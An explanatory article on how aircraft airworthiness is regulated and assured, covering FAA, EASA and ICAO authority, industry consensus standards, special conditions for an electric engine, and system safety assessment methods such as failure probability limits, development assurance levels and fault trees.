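# How technical standards keep aircraft safe, from turbine blades to wire insulation, and what they teach about assuring AI

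## Who approves an aircraft, and which documents bind

Airworthiness is an aircraft's fitness for safe flight. It depends on the design, on how the factory built the individual aircraft, and on how well its owner maintains it. A government must approve all three before an airliner may carry passengers, and the evidence for that approval rests on thousands of technical standards, covering details as small as how wire insulation behaves in a flame. Legislatures, regulators, engineering societies and aircraft makers all write these standards. Some are law, others describe one acceptable way to comply with the law, and many are private documents that bind nobody until someone with authority refers to them.

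### The FAA, EASA and ICAO

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves aircraft. Federal law (49 U.S.C. § 44702) allows its Administrator to issue certificates for aircraft designs, their production and individual aircraft, as well as for pilots, airlines and airports. The FAA also writes the detailed safety regulations, and it can order operators to repair or stop flying aircraft it has already approved.

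But the FAA's discretion has limits. Section 44704 of the U.S. Code, *Type certificates, production certificates, airworthiness certificates, and design and production organization certificates* (2019), provides that the Administrator "shall issue" a type certificate, the approval of a design, on finding that the product is properly designed and manufactured, performs properly and meets the minimum standards. So the FAA has no general power to refuse a certificate to an adequate design because a safer one was possible. To require more of every manufacturer, it has to change the regulations to raise the minimum standards.

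The European Union divides the work among several bodies. The framework statute is the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2018/1139* (2018), known in the industry as the Basic Regulation. Under it, the European Commission adopts implementing rules that apply directly as law in every member state. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approves aircraft designs for the whole Union and writes the technical specifications, but it cannot make them general law on its own. Each individual aircraft gets its certificate from the national authority of the country that registers it.

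Neither the FAA nor EASA answers to a world regulator. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, was created by the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), the treaty that governments signed in Chicago. ICAO does not certify aircraft. Its Council adopts standards and attaches them to the treaty as annexes, now 19 in total, of which Annex 8 covers airworthiness. In *International Standards and Recommended Practices*, ICAO distinguishes a Standard, to which states "will conform", from a Recommended Practice, to which they "will endeavour to conform". A state can still depart from a Standard, but it must notify ICAO of the difference. ICAO calls the interpretation and implementation of its standards a "sovereign regulatory responsibility" of each state's authorities, and says it cannot close a country's airspace at will or shut down a route.

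The only pressure to meet ICAO's minimum standards comes from other governments. Under Article 31 of the Convention, every aircraft on an international flight needs a certificate of airworthiness issued or validated by its state of registry. Under Article 33, other states must recognise that certificate if the requirements behind it meet or exceed ICAO's minimum standards. If a country's requirements fall below the minimum, other countries may refuse to recognise its certificates and turn its aircraft away.

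Annex 8 contains broad standards for national authorities to apply, according to *Introduction to ICAO Annex 8 Role & Purpose* by the training firm Sofema Online. Sofema's *ICAO Airworthiness Considerations* quotes a definition from the annex under which each state establishes, adopts or accepts the "comprehensive and detailed airworthiness codes". The engineering detail is therefore in the American and European codes and in the documents beneath them.

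### The documents behind one wire

The layers are easier to see in a single part, such as the insulated copper wire that runs behind an airliner's cabin wall and feeds a seat-back screen.

The statute has the highest authority. In it, Congress requires a design to meet the "regulations and minimum standards" that the FAA Administrator prescribes, and leaves the rules on wiring to the agency.

Airworthiness regulations come next. They are legally binding safety requirements for aircraft, engines or propellers. The FAA's airworthiness code for airliners is Part 25 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which collects the rules that federal agencies issue under statutes. Regulators treat all of an aircraft's wires, connectors and supports as one system, the electrical wiring interconnection system (EWIS). Section 25.1703, *Function and installation*, governs the choice of wire. Each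 EWIS component must be "of a kind and design appropriate to its intended function", and whoever selects a wire must take its known characteristics into account to minimise the risk of damage, including damage from arc tracking, in which electrical arcing turns insulation into conducting carbon and so spreads along a bundle of wires.

The FAA does not prescribe an insulating material or thickness here. A neighbouring rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) is more concrete and requires wire insulation anywhere in the airplane to be self-extinguishing when tested under an appendix to Part 25.

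Europe's counterpart to Part 25 is CS-25. EASA's *FAQ n.19117* explains that certification specifications like this one are non-binding technical standards until EASA and an applicant agree on a certification basis, the list of requirements that the particular design must meet. From then on they bind that applicant, so CS-25 has much the same force as Part 25 for a manufacturer in the middle of a project.

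An applicant shows that a regulation is met by using a means of compliance, which is a method the regulator accepts for that purpose. The FAA publishes many of these in advisory circulars, which are not law; each describes one way of meeting a regulation, and an applicant may propose another. The circular that covers the wire is Advisory Circular 25.1701-1, and Lectromec, a company that tests aircraft wiring, quotes a relevant passage from it. Equipment on an aircraft has to function properly, but the FAA's guidance is that the picture quality of a seat-back screen is not a safety issue and so not a certification issue. The wire's failure, however, can be a hazard whether it serves the entertainment system or a system that the pilots depend on.

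EASA's equivalent is the acceptable means of compliance, or AMC. It is also non-binding, but an applicant who follows it satisfactorily is presumed to comply with the rule, while one who uses another method must provide evidence that it meets the rule's intent. Applicants therefore have a strong reason to follow the AMC.

Below this level, the documents are private. SAE International, an engineering society, publishes AS22759, a family of specifications for wire with fluoropolymer insulation. Committees of industry engineers set its requirements, such as dimensions, temperature ratings and tests. No statute requires an aircraft maker to use AS22759. Many makers also write their own specifications, which bind suppliers through purchase contracts. Boeing, for example, has bought wire to its own specification, BMS 13-60.

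While an engineer is still choosing a wire, the company specification has the least legal force in this ranking. It becomes binding once the FAA approves a design that calls for it. The approved design consists of drawings and specifications, and under the U.S. Code every aircraft built to that design must conform to the certificate. If the drawing calls for BMS 13-60 wire, an aircraft fitted with a different wire does not conform, even if the substitute would pass every test in Part 25. The maker would first have to get the design change approved.

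Legislators can change how much detail goes in the regulation and how much is left to private standards. Congress did this for small airplanes in the Small Airplane Revitalization Act of 2013, which told the FAA to replace prescriptive requirements with performance-based ones and to rely on consensus standards for the specific designs and technologies that would meet them.

### Design, factory, aircraft

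The FAA's procedures for approving aircraft are in Part 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and the approvals come in three stages.

The FAA approves an aircraft's design by issuing a type certificate. It must investigate each application and either carry out the tests it considers necessary for safety or require the applicant to do so. In practice, the FAA authorises manufacturers' own staff to make many of the findings on its behalf, which is called delegation. Companies other than the original manufacturer can also get approval for a modification, such as a new cabin entertainment system, through a supplemental type certificate.

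The production certificate allows a manufacturer to build copies of an aircraft whose design is already approved. According to the National Academies, the American scientific advisory body, it attests that the manufacturer is able to build the aircraft to that design. Before issuing the certificate, the FAA must inspect a copy and may require tests of it.

The airworthiness certificate belongs to one aircraft. The registered owner applies for it, and the FAA issues it once an inspection has shown that the aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly. Guidance on issuing these certificates changes faster than the statute does. AviationPros reports in *FAA Publishes Order 8130.2M, Updating Guidance for Airworthiness Certification of Aircraft* that a new edition of the FAA's order on the subject cancels one dated 30 January 2026.

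The wire could go wrong at any of these stages. If its insulation chars at a temperature that the cabin wall reaches in ordinary use, the fault is in the design, and every aircraft of the type has it. If the factory uses the wrong reel of wire for a month, the design is sound but that month's output is defective. If a mechanic leaves the wire rubbing against a bracket, only that aircraft is unfit to fly. The regulator examines the design closely once and afterwards checks only that each copy matches it, which saves work. But an error in the original approval passes into every copy, however exactly the factory follows the design.

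### Airworthiness directives

Some design errors come to light only after hundreds of aircraft have been certified and entered service. The FAA then issues an airworthiness directive (AD), a legally binding order to inspect, repair or change those aircraft. Part 39 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Airworthiness Directives* (2002), requires the FAA to find first that a product is unsafe in some respect, and second that others of the same design probably have the same defect or will develop it. A defect caused by poor maintenance of a single aircraft does not meet the second condition.

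A directive can require inspections, repairs and operating limits. Anyone who operates an aircraft that does not comply commits a separate violation with each flight. Owners who have altered the affected part must still comply, and if the alteration interferes with the required work, they must ask the FAA to approve an alternative method. Other owners may also propose an alternative if it provides an acceptable level of safety. Many operators may fly the aircraft to a repair facility for the work. Others can apply for a special permit, which the FAA may refuse if it judges the aircraft unsafe to move.

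Manufacturers issue their own notices, such as service bulletins and service letters, which bind operators only if a regulator makes them mandatory. The FAA often does this by incorporating the notice into a directive. If the two conflict, the directive prevails. Like the wire specification on the approved drawing, the notice is binding because a binding document refers to it.

### Which year's rules apply

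Regulators repeatedly amend Part 25, so it can change during the years it takes to design a new airliner. Under section 21.17 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Designation of applicable regulations*, the FAA generally judges a new design by the requirements in effect on the date of the application, plus any special conditions it prescribes. This gives the manufacturer a fixed target. The manufacturer may choose to meet a later amendment, but it must then also meet every other amendment that the FAA finds directly related.

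An application to certify an airliner lapses after five years unless the FAA agreed to a longer period at the outset. A manufacturer that misses the deadline can apply again or ask for an extension. With an extension, it must choose a new reference date, which determines the rules that apply and can be no more than five years before the certificate is issued. A new airliner therefore normally has to meet rules that were in force no more than five years before its approval.

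They age from that day on, and the manufacturer may go on building the approved design for decades without a new application, as long as the design stays the same. When it wants a longer fuselage or new engines, it usually seeks approval for a derivative, a changed version under the existing type certificate. For example, the FAA certified the first Boeing 737 in 1967, and in 2017 it approved the 737 MAX as an amendment to the same certificate.

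An earlier wording of section 21.101 in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Designation of applicable regulations*, gave the applicant for such a change a broad choice between the regulations in the original type certificate and those in force on the date of the application. The present section, which dates from June 2000, reverses the starting point. Under the current Code of Federal Regulations, the change and the areas that it affects must meet the requirements in force when the manufacturer applies for the change. An applicant may use an earlier amendment in three situations:

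- The FAA finds that the change is not significant.
- The FAA finds that the change does not affect the area, system or component in question.
- The change does affect it, but the FAA finds that compliance with the newer rule would not contribute materially to safety or would be impractical.

Even then the applicant can go back no further than the regulation in the original type certificate, and in some cases not that far.

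The FAA added the EWIS rules to Part 25 in 2007. Suppose a manufacturer applied for its type certificate in 1995 and now wants to lengthen the fuselage and fit new seat-back screens, and the FAA classes the change as significant. The wires to the new screens must meet the current section 25.1703 unless the third exception applies. The wires in the tail may stay under the 1995 rules if the FAA finds that the change does not affect them.

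The case for these exceptions is reasonable. New paperwork adds little to the safety of an unaltered door with thirty years of good service. And if every improvement brought the whole aircraft under the latest rules, some manufacturers would keep building the old version. The weak point is judging what a change affects, because a new engine or a longer body can alter loads and handling far from the redesigned part.

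The FAA has two safeguards against judging a change too narrowly. It must consider each change together with all previous relevant ones, which makes it harder to turn an existing design into a new aircraft through a series of small changes. A change is also automatically significant if it does not retain the general configuration or the principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold. Both safeguards depend on someone noticing that an assumption has failed.

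Airworthiness directives alone cannot close the gap, because the FAA must first find an unsafe condition, and a rule's age does not count as one. For airliners, the FAA has therefore put certain later safety improvements in a separate code, Part 26. Applicants for a design change must meet Part 26 whatever exceptions they use, unless they already comply with a corresponding newer amendment of Part 25. On subjects Part 26 does not cover, two airliners built on the same day may lawfully meet versions of Part 25 that are decades apart.

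## How an industry standard is written and gains legal force

Committees of engineers draft private standards such as SAE's wire specification, and a regulator may later accept them as a means of compliance.

### The committees and their ballots

Four standards organisations matter most in aviation. SAE International, once the Society of Automotive Engineers, covers materials, wire and methods of safety assessment as well as cars. Its committee members serve as individual engineers, although their employers usually pay for their time. RTCA, an American non-profit founded in 1935 to deal with aviation radio, writes standards for avionics, often at the FAA's request. EUROCAE is its European counterpart. The two frequently run joint committees and publish the same technical text under different numbers, so the software standard DO-178C is ED-12C in Europe. EUROCAE also works with SAE, for instance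 on the machine-learning standard ED-324/ARP6983. ASTM International, formerly the American Society for Testing and Materials, serves many industries, and its committee F44 covers small airplanes.

Manufacturers, suppliers, operators and regulators send people to these committees. At RTCA, a governing committee approves the terms of reference, and a special committee of volunteers writes the draft and circulates it for comment. The volunteers must resolve the comments before the governing committee will approve publication. EUROCAE holds an open consultation at the same stage.

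ASTM approves standards by formal ballot. A member proposes a work item, and a small group writes the draft. The draft goes first to a subcommittee, where at least 60% of the voting members must return a ballot and two-thirds of the votes for or against must be in favour. It then goes to the full committee, where 90% of those votes must be in favour. Anyone who votes against a draft must give a reason in writing, and the subcommittee can set that objection aside only by a two-thirds vote. ASTM lists its unfinished work publicly. One entry, ASTM International's *ASTM WK97880* (2026), covers a light-sport aircraft standard that ASTM started on 26 January 2026 and has since put to a subcommittee ballot.

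An ASTM standard gains standing with the FAA only after the agency accepts it. The FAA reviews the published text and announces in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, which edition it accepts and with what changes. The FAA notice *Accepted Means of Compliance (MOC); Airworthiness Standards* (2025) cites a 1995 statute and a White House circular as the basis for the agency's part in drafting such standards. It also describes itself as guidance that is "not legally binding in its own right". But, as with EASA's AMC, an applicant who chooses another method has more to prove.

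### Technical Standard Orders

A Technical Standard Order (TSO) sets the minimum performance for one kind of equipment, such as a seat, a transponder or a battery. The FAA often bases a TSO on an industry document. TSO-C179b, on rechargeable lithium batteries, uses RTCA's DO-311A, which includes a test of what happens during thermal runaway, when cells overheat uncontrollably.

A battery maker that wants a TSO authorisation must meet the order, and therefore RTCA's text, unless the FAA approves a deviation that gives equivalent safety. The authorisation covers the battery's design and production, and the maker can then sell the same model for many kinds of aircraft. It doesn't cover installation, so whoever fits the battery must still show that it suits the particular airplane. Gas that disperses harmlessly from one compartment may build up in another.

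### Prescriptive and performance-based rules

A prescriptive rule specifies a feature or a test, while a performance-based rule specifies a result. Part 23, the US rules for small airplanes, has used both kinds to address spins, in which a stalled airplane descends while rotating. The old Part 23 generally required a single-engine airplane in the normal category to recover from a one-turn or three-second spin, whichever took longer, within one additional turn. The current section 23.2150 instead requires that a single-engine airplane not certified for aerobatics have no tendency to depart inadvertently from controlled flight.

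The old test measured recovery. But most loss-of-control accidents in these airplanes begin at low altitude, according to the FAA, and a pilot that low may hit the ground before recovering. An airplane could therefore pass the test and still be prone to these accidents.

The FAA gave broader reasons for the rewrite in its *Revision of Airworthiness Standards for Normal, Utility, Acrobatic, and Commuter Category Airplanes* (2016). Part 23 sorted airplanes by weight and type of propulsion, on the assumption that light airplanes were simple. When manufacturers began building fast, complex light airplanes, the FAA tightened the rules, and the stricter requirements also applied to simple designs. An advisory committee reported a prevailing view in the industry that avoiding novel designs was the only way to limit the business risk of certification. The committee also identified prescriptive requirements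 as a major barrier to fitting safety improvements in existing airplanes.

AOPA, an American association of aircraft owners and pilots, explains in *Part 23 reform* that the new rules sort airplanes into four levels by maximum seating, and separately into low-speed and high-speed designs, divided at 250 knots. The FAA estimated that the rewrite would cost $3.9 million and bring benefits of $27.8 million, before discounting, including $17.9 million from improved safety. It made these estimates before anyone had certified an airplane under the new rules.

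Section 23.2150 is performance-based, so it doesn't specify which manoeuvres to fly or how far the airplane may roll before the result counts as a failure. Under the new Part 23, an ASTM committee is usually the first to supply such details.

### What the FAA declined to accept in ASTM F3264-25

On 18 November 2026 the FAA accepted ASTM F3264-25 as a means of compliance for 65 sections of Part 23, AVweb reported. F3264-25 mainly lists which other ASTM standards address each section of the regulation. ASTM International's *Standard Specification for Normal Category Aeroplanes Certification* (2025) describes the listed standards as ones that the committee considers mature enough for general use and proposes to aviation authorities for acceptance.

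The FAA's *Part 23 Accepted Means of Compliance Based on ASTM Consensus Standards* (2026) covers 50 of these documents. It accepts 32 with no changes except a general instruction to read "shall" as "must", and it amends or restricts the other 18.

The FAA's fullest explanation concerns stalls. The agency wants accepted standards to address loss of control at low altitude, so it requires single-engine airplanes not certified for aerobatics to demonstrate enhanced low-speed characteristics. Below 25,000 feet, a pilot using the controls normally must be able to keep roll or heading changes within 20 degrees while entering and recovering from a stall. The FAA did not accept for general use the committee's "departure aversion" standard, an alternative way of showing that an airplane resists losing control, but manufacturers may still propose parts of it for individual projects. The agency also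 removed descent arrest systems as evidence of compliance, because section 23.2150 is about preventing loss of control, whereas these systems may make the resulting fall survivable. The FAA was less strict than the committee on spin resistance, which a manufacturer may demonstrate without the committee's points system or its additional safety features.

Electric propulsion is the largest gap. The FAA did not generally accept either the ASTM standard for electric propulsion systems or the one for electrical systems on electric and hybrid airplanes, though applicants may propose them project by project. The table includes a general warning that the accepted methods are for traditional airplanes and that novel designs need separate evaluation, but it lists no technical objection to either standard.

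The FAA also rejected many of the committee's tables of which requirements apply to which airplanes. The FAA's Policy and Standards Division will decide that instead. The agency gives no reason, but the change prevents the committee from using those tables to exempt a whole class of airplanes from a requirement.

The FAA rewrote much of the ASTM standard for installing rechargeable lithium batteries. It added tests from RTCA's DO-311A and asked for video of the thermal runaway test. It also limited replacements to the same part number from the same manufacturer, unless the owner obtains a new approval. In another standard, on how aircraft systems interact with the structure, it replaced "extremely improbable" with a probability of 10⁻⁹ for the largest airplanes under Part 23 and 10⁻⁸ for the rest.

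### When no standard fits

When existing regulations do not adequately cover a novel or unusual design feature, the FAA can write special conditions, which are additional safety requirements for that feature. They become part of the certification basis and bind the applicant.

ZeroAvia, a company developing hydrogen-electric propulsion, applied in May 2024 for a type certificate for its ZA601 electric engine. The engine is part of a 600-kilowatt system that the company plans to fit first to the Cessna Caravan, a single-engine utility airplane, according to AIN (2026). The engine regulations, Part 33, date from 1965 and were written for engines that burn fuel. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2026) therefore keeps the parts of Part 33 that suit an electric engine and adds 33 conditions.

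Some of these conditions apply an existing rule, such as the one on materials, to an engine it wouldn't otherwise cover. Others are needed because the physics is different. Expanding gas drives a turbine, whereas electric current directly controls the speed of an electric motor, so different failures could make the motor spin too fast. The high-voltage wiring also needs protection against arcing, which could start a fire. Inspectors normally take an engine apart after its endurance tests, but some electrical assemblies can't be opened without destroying them, so the FAA allows another form of evaluation under restrictive criteria. The FAA also dropped an assumption in the turbine rules that complete loss of power is a minor event for the engine, because experience with single-engine airplanes had shown that the hazard can be greater.

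Before publishing the conditions, the FAA settled the main points with ZeroAvia in issue papers. An issue paper describes a certification question, gives the positions of the FAA and the applicant, and records how they resolve it. CAPA's *FAA publishes special conditions for ZeroAvia electric engine* (2026) reports that one paper, G-1, covered the certification basis and another, P-1, covered the special conditions. For more familiar designs, the FAA's *Small Airplane Issues List* (2026) shows applicants which subjects may call for an issue paper.

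The FAA published its proposed conditions in January 2026, about twenty months after the application. Nobody commented, and the final version took effect on 18 March. It applies only to the ZA601 and any later model on the same type certificate with the same feature. The FAA had already written special conditions for magniX's electric engines, and its *Special Conditions* (2024) covers Safran's.

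This approach tailors the rules to each design, but repeating it for every applicant is slow, and competitors can't be sure in advance what the FAA will require of them. Mondaq's *Congress Seeks To Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification* describes a congressional hearing in December 2025 at which manufacturers complained of missing standards and a lack of transparency. A bill that a Senate committee approved in July 2026 would make the FAA specify when it requires an issue paper. The usual long-term remedy is to turn repeated individual decisions into general rules. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates*, reports that in June 2026 the FAA proposed doing this for airliners by incorporating frequently used approvals into Part 25.

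### Should the industry write the standards?

The best argument for industry committees is that their members are the people who know the technology. In the ZeroAvia case, for example, the FAA had to write rules for an engine that its regulations did not cover. It drew on a 2018 ASTM standard for electric propulsion, along with the magniX conditions and information about ZeroAvia's design.

Committees also help countries align their rules. Foreign authorities sat on the advisory committee for the Part 23 rewrite, and the FAA adopted a numbering scheme that EASA had suggested so that the American and European rules would match. Each authority can still reject all or part of a standard, but it is less likely to be surprised by a text that its own staff helped draft.

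The claim about speed also holds up, with a qualification. The Part 23 rewrite began with a study in 2008 and took effect in August 2017. The FAA then accepted six editions of F3264 in under nine years. It accepted the 2017 edition in its *Accepted Means of Compliance; Airworthiness Standards* (2018), and later editions in similar notices in September 2020, March 2022, May 2024, May 2025 and November 2026. However, ASTM's page for the latest edition dates from 12 November 2025, so the FAA accepted it about a year later.

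Critics reasonably object that this lets companies write their own rules, since a manufacturer has an interest in tests that its existing products pass. The public had little visible part in the Part 23 rewrite. Individuals sent about 30 of the 692 comments the FAA received, and industry and foreign authorities sent the rest. Commenters overwhelmingly supported the proposal, but most of them stood to gain from it, so their support is weak evidence of its merit.

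ASTM's voting rules offer some protection against control by producers. Each organisation has one official vote on a committee, and producers may not outvote the other members combined. But those other members include "users", which may be other aviation companies with much the same interest in keeping costs down.

The better safeguard is the regulator's power to refuse, and the 2025 and 2026 notices suggest that the FAA uses it. In both, the FAA replaced the same clause on engine mounts with a requirement to withstand 18 times the force of gravity. ASTM had issued a new edition of that standard between the two notices, but its committee had kept the wording that the FAA would not accept.

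The same comparison shows that the FAA's review can miss needed changes. In 2025 the FAA accepted without changes an ASTM guide to calculating whether an airplane has enough electrical power. In 2026 it amended the same edition, removing, among other things, an instruction to treat night flight as the worst case. Applicants should now use their safety assessment to choose the worst case. The 32 documents accepted without changes in 2026 may also turn out to need them, and the safeguard depends on the FAA having enough experts of its own to find the problems.

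A second objection is that the texts are for sale. ASTM charges $80 for F3264-25, and an applicant also needs the documents it lists. That is a small sum for a manufacturer, but it discourages outsiders from checking the work. The FAA publishes its amendments for free, but its notice replacing clause 4.1.6 doesn't show what the clause said before. The societies reply that sales pay for the process. In 2023 a federal appeals court ruled against ASTM and two other publishers, holding that a non-profit group could post standards that regulations had incorporated by reference. The ruling probably doesn't extend to F3264-25, which the FAA has accepted only as voluntary guidance.

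Writing standards by consensus can also take too long for the rules that depend on them. The FAA's new rules for light-sport aircraft, known as MOSAIC, appeared in July 2025 and needed new ASTM standards by 24 July 2026. The FAA's acceptance of the standards took effect on 16 July, eight days before the deadline, according to Australian Flying's *FAA Administrator accepts MOSAIC standards* (2026). The rules allow for aircraft with simplified flight controls, but AVweb's *FAA Accepts New MOSAIC Light-Sport Standards* reports that the FAA still had not accepted any standard that would let a manufacturer obtain that designation.

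## How much risk of failure is allowed, and how it is divided among systems

When the FAA replaced the words "extremely improbable" with a probability in an ASTM standard, it used a scale it had long applied to airliners under section 25.1309 of Part 25. That section limits how often an airliner's systems may fail, and it covers nearly all the equipment on board, including ovens and coffee makers. The worse the effect of a failure, the rarer the failure must be.

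### Classes of severity

Section 25.1309 deals with failure conditions, which are the effects of one or more failures on the aircraft and its occupants. A broken wire is a failure, and the resulting failure condition might be a dead reading light or the loss of pitch control, depending on what the wire does.

An earlier version of the section, reproduced in LegalFix's *Equipment, systems, and installations*, had only two levels. A condition that would prevent continued safe flight and landing had to be extremely improbable, and one that would only reduce the capability of the airplane or crew had to be improbable. The FAA's rule *System Safety Assessments* (2024) replaced this wording and defines three classes of condition. Its accompanying advisory circular, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), adds two milder ones. The table's last column gives the usual development assurance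 level (DAL), a grade for how rigorously engineers must develop the system.

| Class | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | Usual DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit | E |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more work; possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C |
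| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on; serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the airplane | 10⁻⁹ | A |

Engineers calculate each probability as an average, dividing the number of times they expect the condition to occur in the life of the whole fleet by the fleet's total flying hours. The limits are approximate, so the FAA may accept a calculated 3 × 10⁻⁹ as being "on the order of" 10⁻⁹.

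In addition, no single failure may cause a catastrophic condition, however unlikely that failure is. Regulators judged early airliners by this fail-safe principle and added probabilities later, as systems became too complex to judge by inspection. The FAA makes an exception for a failure that any knowledgeable, experienced person would agree simply would not occur, but the applicant may not use probabilities to argue for this exception.

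The boundary between hazardous and catastrophic therefore matters a great deal, but it isn't sharp. The FAA counts two or more deaths as "multiple", while a hazardous condition may involve serious or fatal injuries to a "relatively small number" of people other than the flight crew. The FAA had proposed defining this number as one, but withdrew the definition after Airbus, Boeing and others objected that it was too restrictive. It will continue to accept judgements of this number that vary with the size of the airplane.

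### Where one in a billion comes from

British regulators worked out the catastrophic figure for Concorde in the 1960s. According to the FAA's history of the method, they began with a rate of about one severe accident per million flight hours. They estimated roughly that hazards in the design of systems caused 10% of those accidents, so Concorde's systems together should cause fewer than one in ten million hours. Adding up every hazard on the airplane to check this total proved impractical. The regulators instead assumed that an airplane had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

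10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

These inputs were all imprecise, and the 100 was a simplifying assumption. An airliner with 500 such conditions, each exactly at its limit, would have five times the total risk originally allowed.

The FAA defines an "extremely improbable" failure condition as one not anticipated to occur in the total life of all airplanes of a type. Suppose a manufacturer builds 1,000 airplanes and each flies 60,000 hours. A single condition at the limit would occur 0.06 times on average across the fleet, which fits the definition. But 100 such conditions would together produce about six catastrophes, so the limit is tolerable only if most conditions are much rarer than it allows.

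The FAA adopted the British approach in 1982 and has kept the numbers because, it says, safety in service remains acceptable. It attributes that record to the numbers together with fail-safe design and engineering judgement. It also says that the numbers are not accident-rate goals, and that a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

Nobody could verify the figure by testing a single airplane, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Engineers have to calculate it from component failure rates and assumptions about how those failures combine.

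### The safety assessment

Two companion documents describe the usual method for doing this. SAE International's *Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023), known as ARP4754B, covers the development process as a whole. SAE International's *Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* (2023), or ARP4761A, covers the safety analysis. The FAA accepts both documents as means of compliance, and EUROCAE publishes a counterpart to each.

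The work starts with a functional hazard assessment. Engineers list what the airplane must do, such as control its pitch, and ask what would happen if it lost each function or performed it wrongly. Loss of all pitch control is catastrophic, while an unwanted nose-down movement may be minor or catastrophic, depending on its size, the phase of flight and whether the pilots can counter it. They do this before settling the design, so they consider functions rather than particular computers or valves. All the later work depends on the severity class they choose, and they can choose wrongly, as Boeing did with a bearing in the MD-11's engine mount.

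The preliminary system safety assessment tests a proposed design against those classes. If loss of pitch control must stay below 10⁻⁹ per hour and one control channel fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, a single channel is not enough. The engineers might propose two and divide the permitted risk between them. They also write down the requirements this creates, for instance that the channels must not share a power supply.

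In the final system safety assessment, engineers check whether the completed design meets these requirements. By then they have test results and more accurate estimates of failure rates. They can use a failure modes and effects analysis to work upwards from each component, asking how it might fail and what would follow. They can also use a fault tree to work downwards from the failure condition to its possible causes. Each method can reveal causes that the other misses. For example, an intermittent short circuit that defeats a monitor may not appear in a list of the usual ways a component fails.

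According to Jama Software's *ARP4761A Safety Assessment Structure*, ARP4761A also formalises a preliminary and a final assessment of the whole airplane, which filled a gap in the original edition. These assessments are needed because several minor or major failure conditions can combine into a more severe one. An engineer who looks only at the electrical system may not know what else the pilots will be dealing with when it fails.

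Throughout the project, engineers look for common causes, which are events that could defeat several supposedly independent parts together. The FAA describes three kinds of study:

- Zonal safety analysis examines everything installed in one area of the airplane. It might find that a leaking pipe could soak the connectors of both control channels.
- Particular risk analysis follows one outside event, such as a tyre burst, bird strike or fire, through all the systems it could damage.
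- Common mode analysis looks for shared errors in specification, design, manufacture or maintenance, such as a mechanic making the same mistake on both channels.

### Development assurance levels

Failure rates describe hardware that breaks. They do not cover mistakes in requirements or design, and software has no such rate because it does not wear out. Engineers can find these mistakes in a simple system by testing it exhaustively. A complex system has too many possible states for that, so the FAA accepts a disciplined development process as evidence instead. The development assurance level (DAL) sets how demanding that process must be.

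Engineers first assign a level to each function according to the worst failure condition it could cause. Pitch control gets level A because losing it would be catastrophic. They then assign levels to the software and electronics that perform the function. The companion guidelines, ARP4761A, now have an appendix dedicated to these assignments (Balashova, 2024, *Release of ARP4754B*).

A system's architecture can lower the level required of its functions. If a catastrophe requires errors in two independently developed functions, the applicant may develop one to level A and the other to at least level C, or both to level B. Two computers running the same program don't qualify, because one programming error would affect both. The applicant must show that the two functions' development does not share such errors.

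### A fault tree with two channels

A fault tree starts with the failure condition at the top and branches down to the failures that could produce it. Where several failures must occur together, engineers multiply their probabilities, provided the failures are independent. Where any one of several failures is enough, engineers add the probabilities, which is a close approximation when they are small.

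Suppose an airplane loses pitch control only if channels A and B both fail, and each fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour. If both work at the start of a one-hour flight, the probability of losing both is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰, which is a tenth of the limit for a catastrophic condition.

Now suppose that B is a standby channel whose failure is latent, meaning that it goes unnoticed until an inspection or a second failure reveals it. Mechanics test B every 500 flight hours. Just after a test, the chance that B has already failed is close to zero. Just before the next one, it is about 500 × 10⁻⁵, or 1 in 200. The average is half that, 2.5 × 10⁻³. Multiplying by A's failure rate gives 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is 25 times the limit even though the components are as reliable as before.

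A common cause raises the risk even more. Suppose the crew would notice either failure at once, but 1% of failures affect both channels. Both channels would then fail together at a rate of 0.01 × 10⁻⁵, or 10⁻⁷ per hour, a thousand times the original result. Even if each channel became ten times more reliable, the rate would fall only to 10⁻⁸. To reach 10⁻⁹ with the original channels, the engineers would have to show that no more than one failure in 10,000 affects both.

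Tests could hardly measure such a small fraction, so much of the assessment concerns pipe routes, power supplies and maintenance errors. The FAA also defines a single failure as any set of failures that the applicant cannot show to be independent. If one event can disable both channels, the design violates the ban on single failures, whatever probability the fault tree gives.

The data used in fault trees are another weakness. For some outside conditions, the FAA publishes probabilities that applicants may use without further justification. Its table gives two probabilities that a flight will need its stall warning, and they differ by a factor of 2,500: 1 in 100 flights, from in-service observation, and 4 in a million, from a 2017 study by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre. A fault tree is very useful for comparing designs and finding missing backups, but the final probability it gives is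 less trustworthy.

### Latent failures and the 1-in-1,000 limit

An average across the fleet can hide the risk to one airplane. If its standby channel has failed unnoticed, that airplane may fly for hundreds of hours when just one more failure would be catastrophic. The FAA acknowledged in 2024 that its regulations did not prevent it from certifying a design that allows this, and that insufficient standards for latent (undetected) failures had contributed to some accidents and incidents.

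The new rule covers "significant latent failures", meaning latent failures that could lead to a hazardous or catastrophic condition in combination with one or more other failures or events. The applicant must eliminate each of these as far as practical, for example by adding a monitor that alerts the crew. If that is impractical, the applicant must minimize the time the failure can go unnoticed. Neither requirement applies if the applicant shows that the system would still meet the probability limits with the latent failure already present.

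There are stricter conditions when just two failures would be catastrophic and either could stay latent for more than one flight. The applicant must then show that:

- Further fault tolerance, such as another backup or monitor, is impractical.
- With any one latent failure already present, the remaining probability of catastrophe is remote, or about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour.
- The probabilities of the latent failures that could combine with any one active failure add up to no more than 1 in 1,000.

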